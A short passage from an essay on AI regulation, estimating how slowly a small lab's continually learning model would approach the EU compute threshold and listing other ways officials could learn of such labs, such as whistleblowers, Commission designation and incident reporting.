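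Suppose the small lab's model has 100 billion parameters and learns from 500 million tokens a day, as many as the 50 researchers in the first lab used. At six operations per parameter per token, that adds 3 × 10^20 FLOP a day. The model would need another 7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the EU's threshold, which would take more than 60 years. In the meantime, it could learn almost anything its users taught it, including things it could not do when it was tested.

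Officials would have to learn about such a lab by some means other than compute. A whistleblower could come forward, or the European Commission could designate the model after an alert from its Scientific Panel. A duty to report serious incidents could also apply to developers of every size, and it would require nothing of a lab until something went wrong. For a lab that small, however, the incident might be the first thing officials heard about it.
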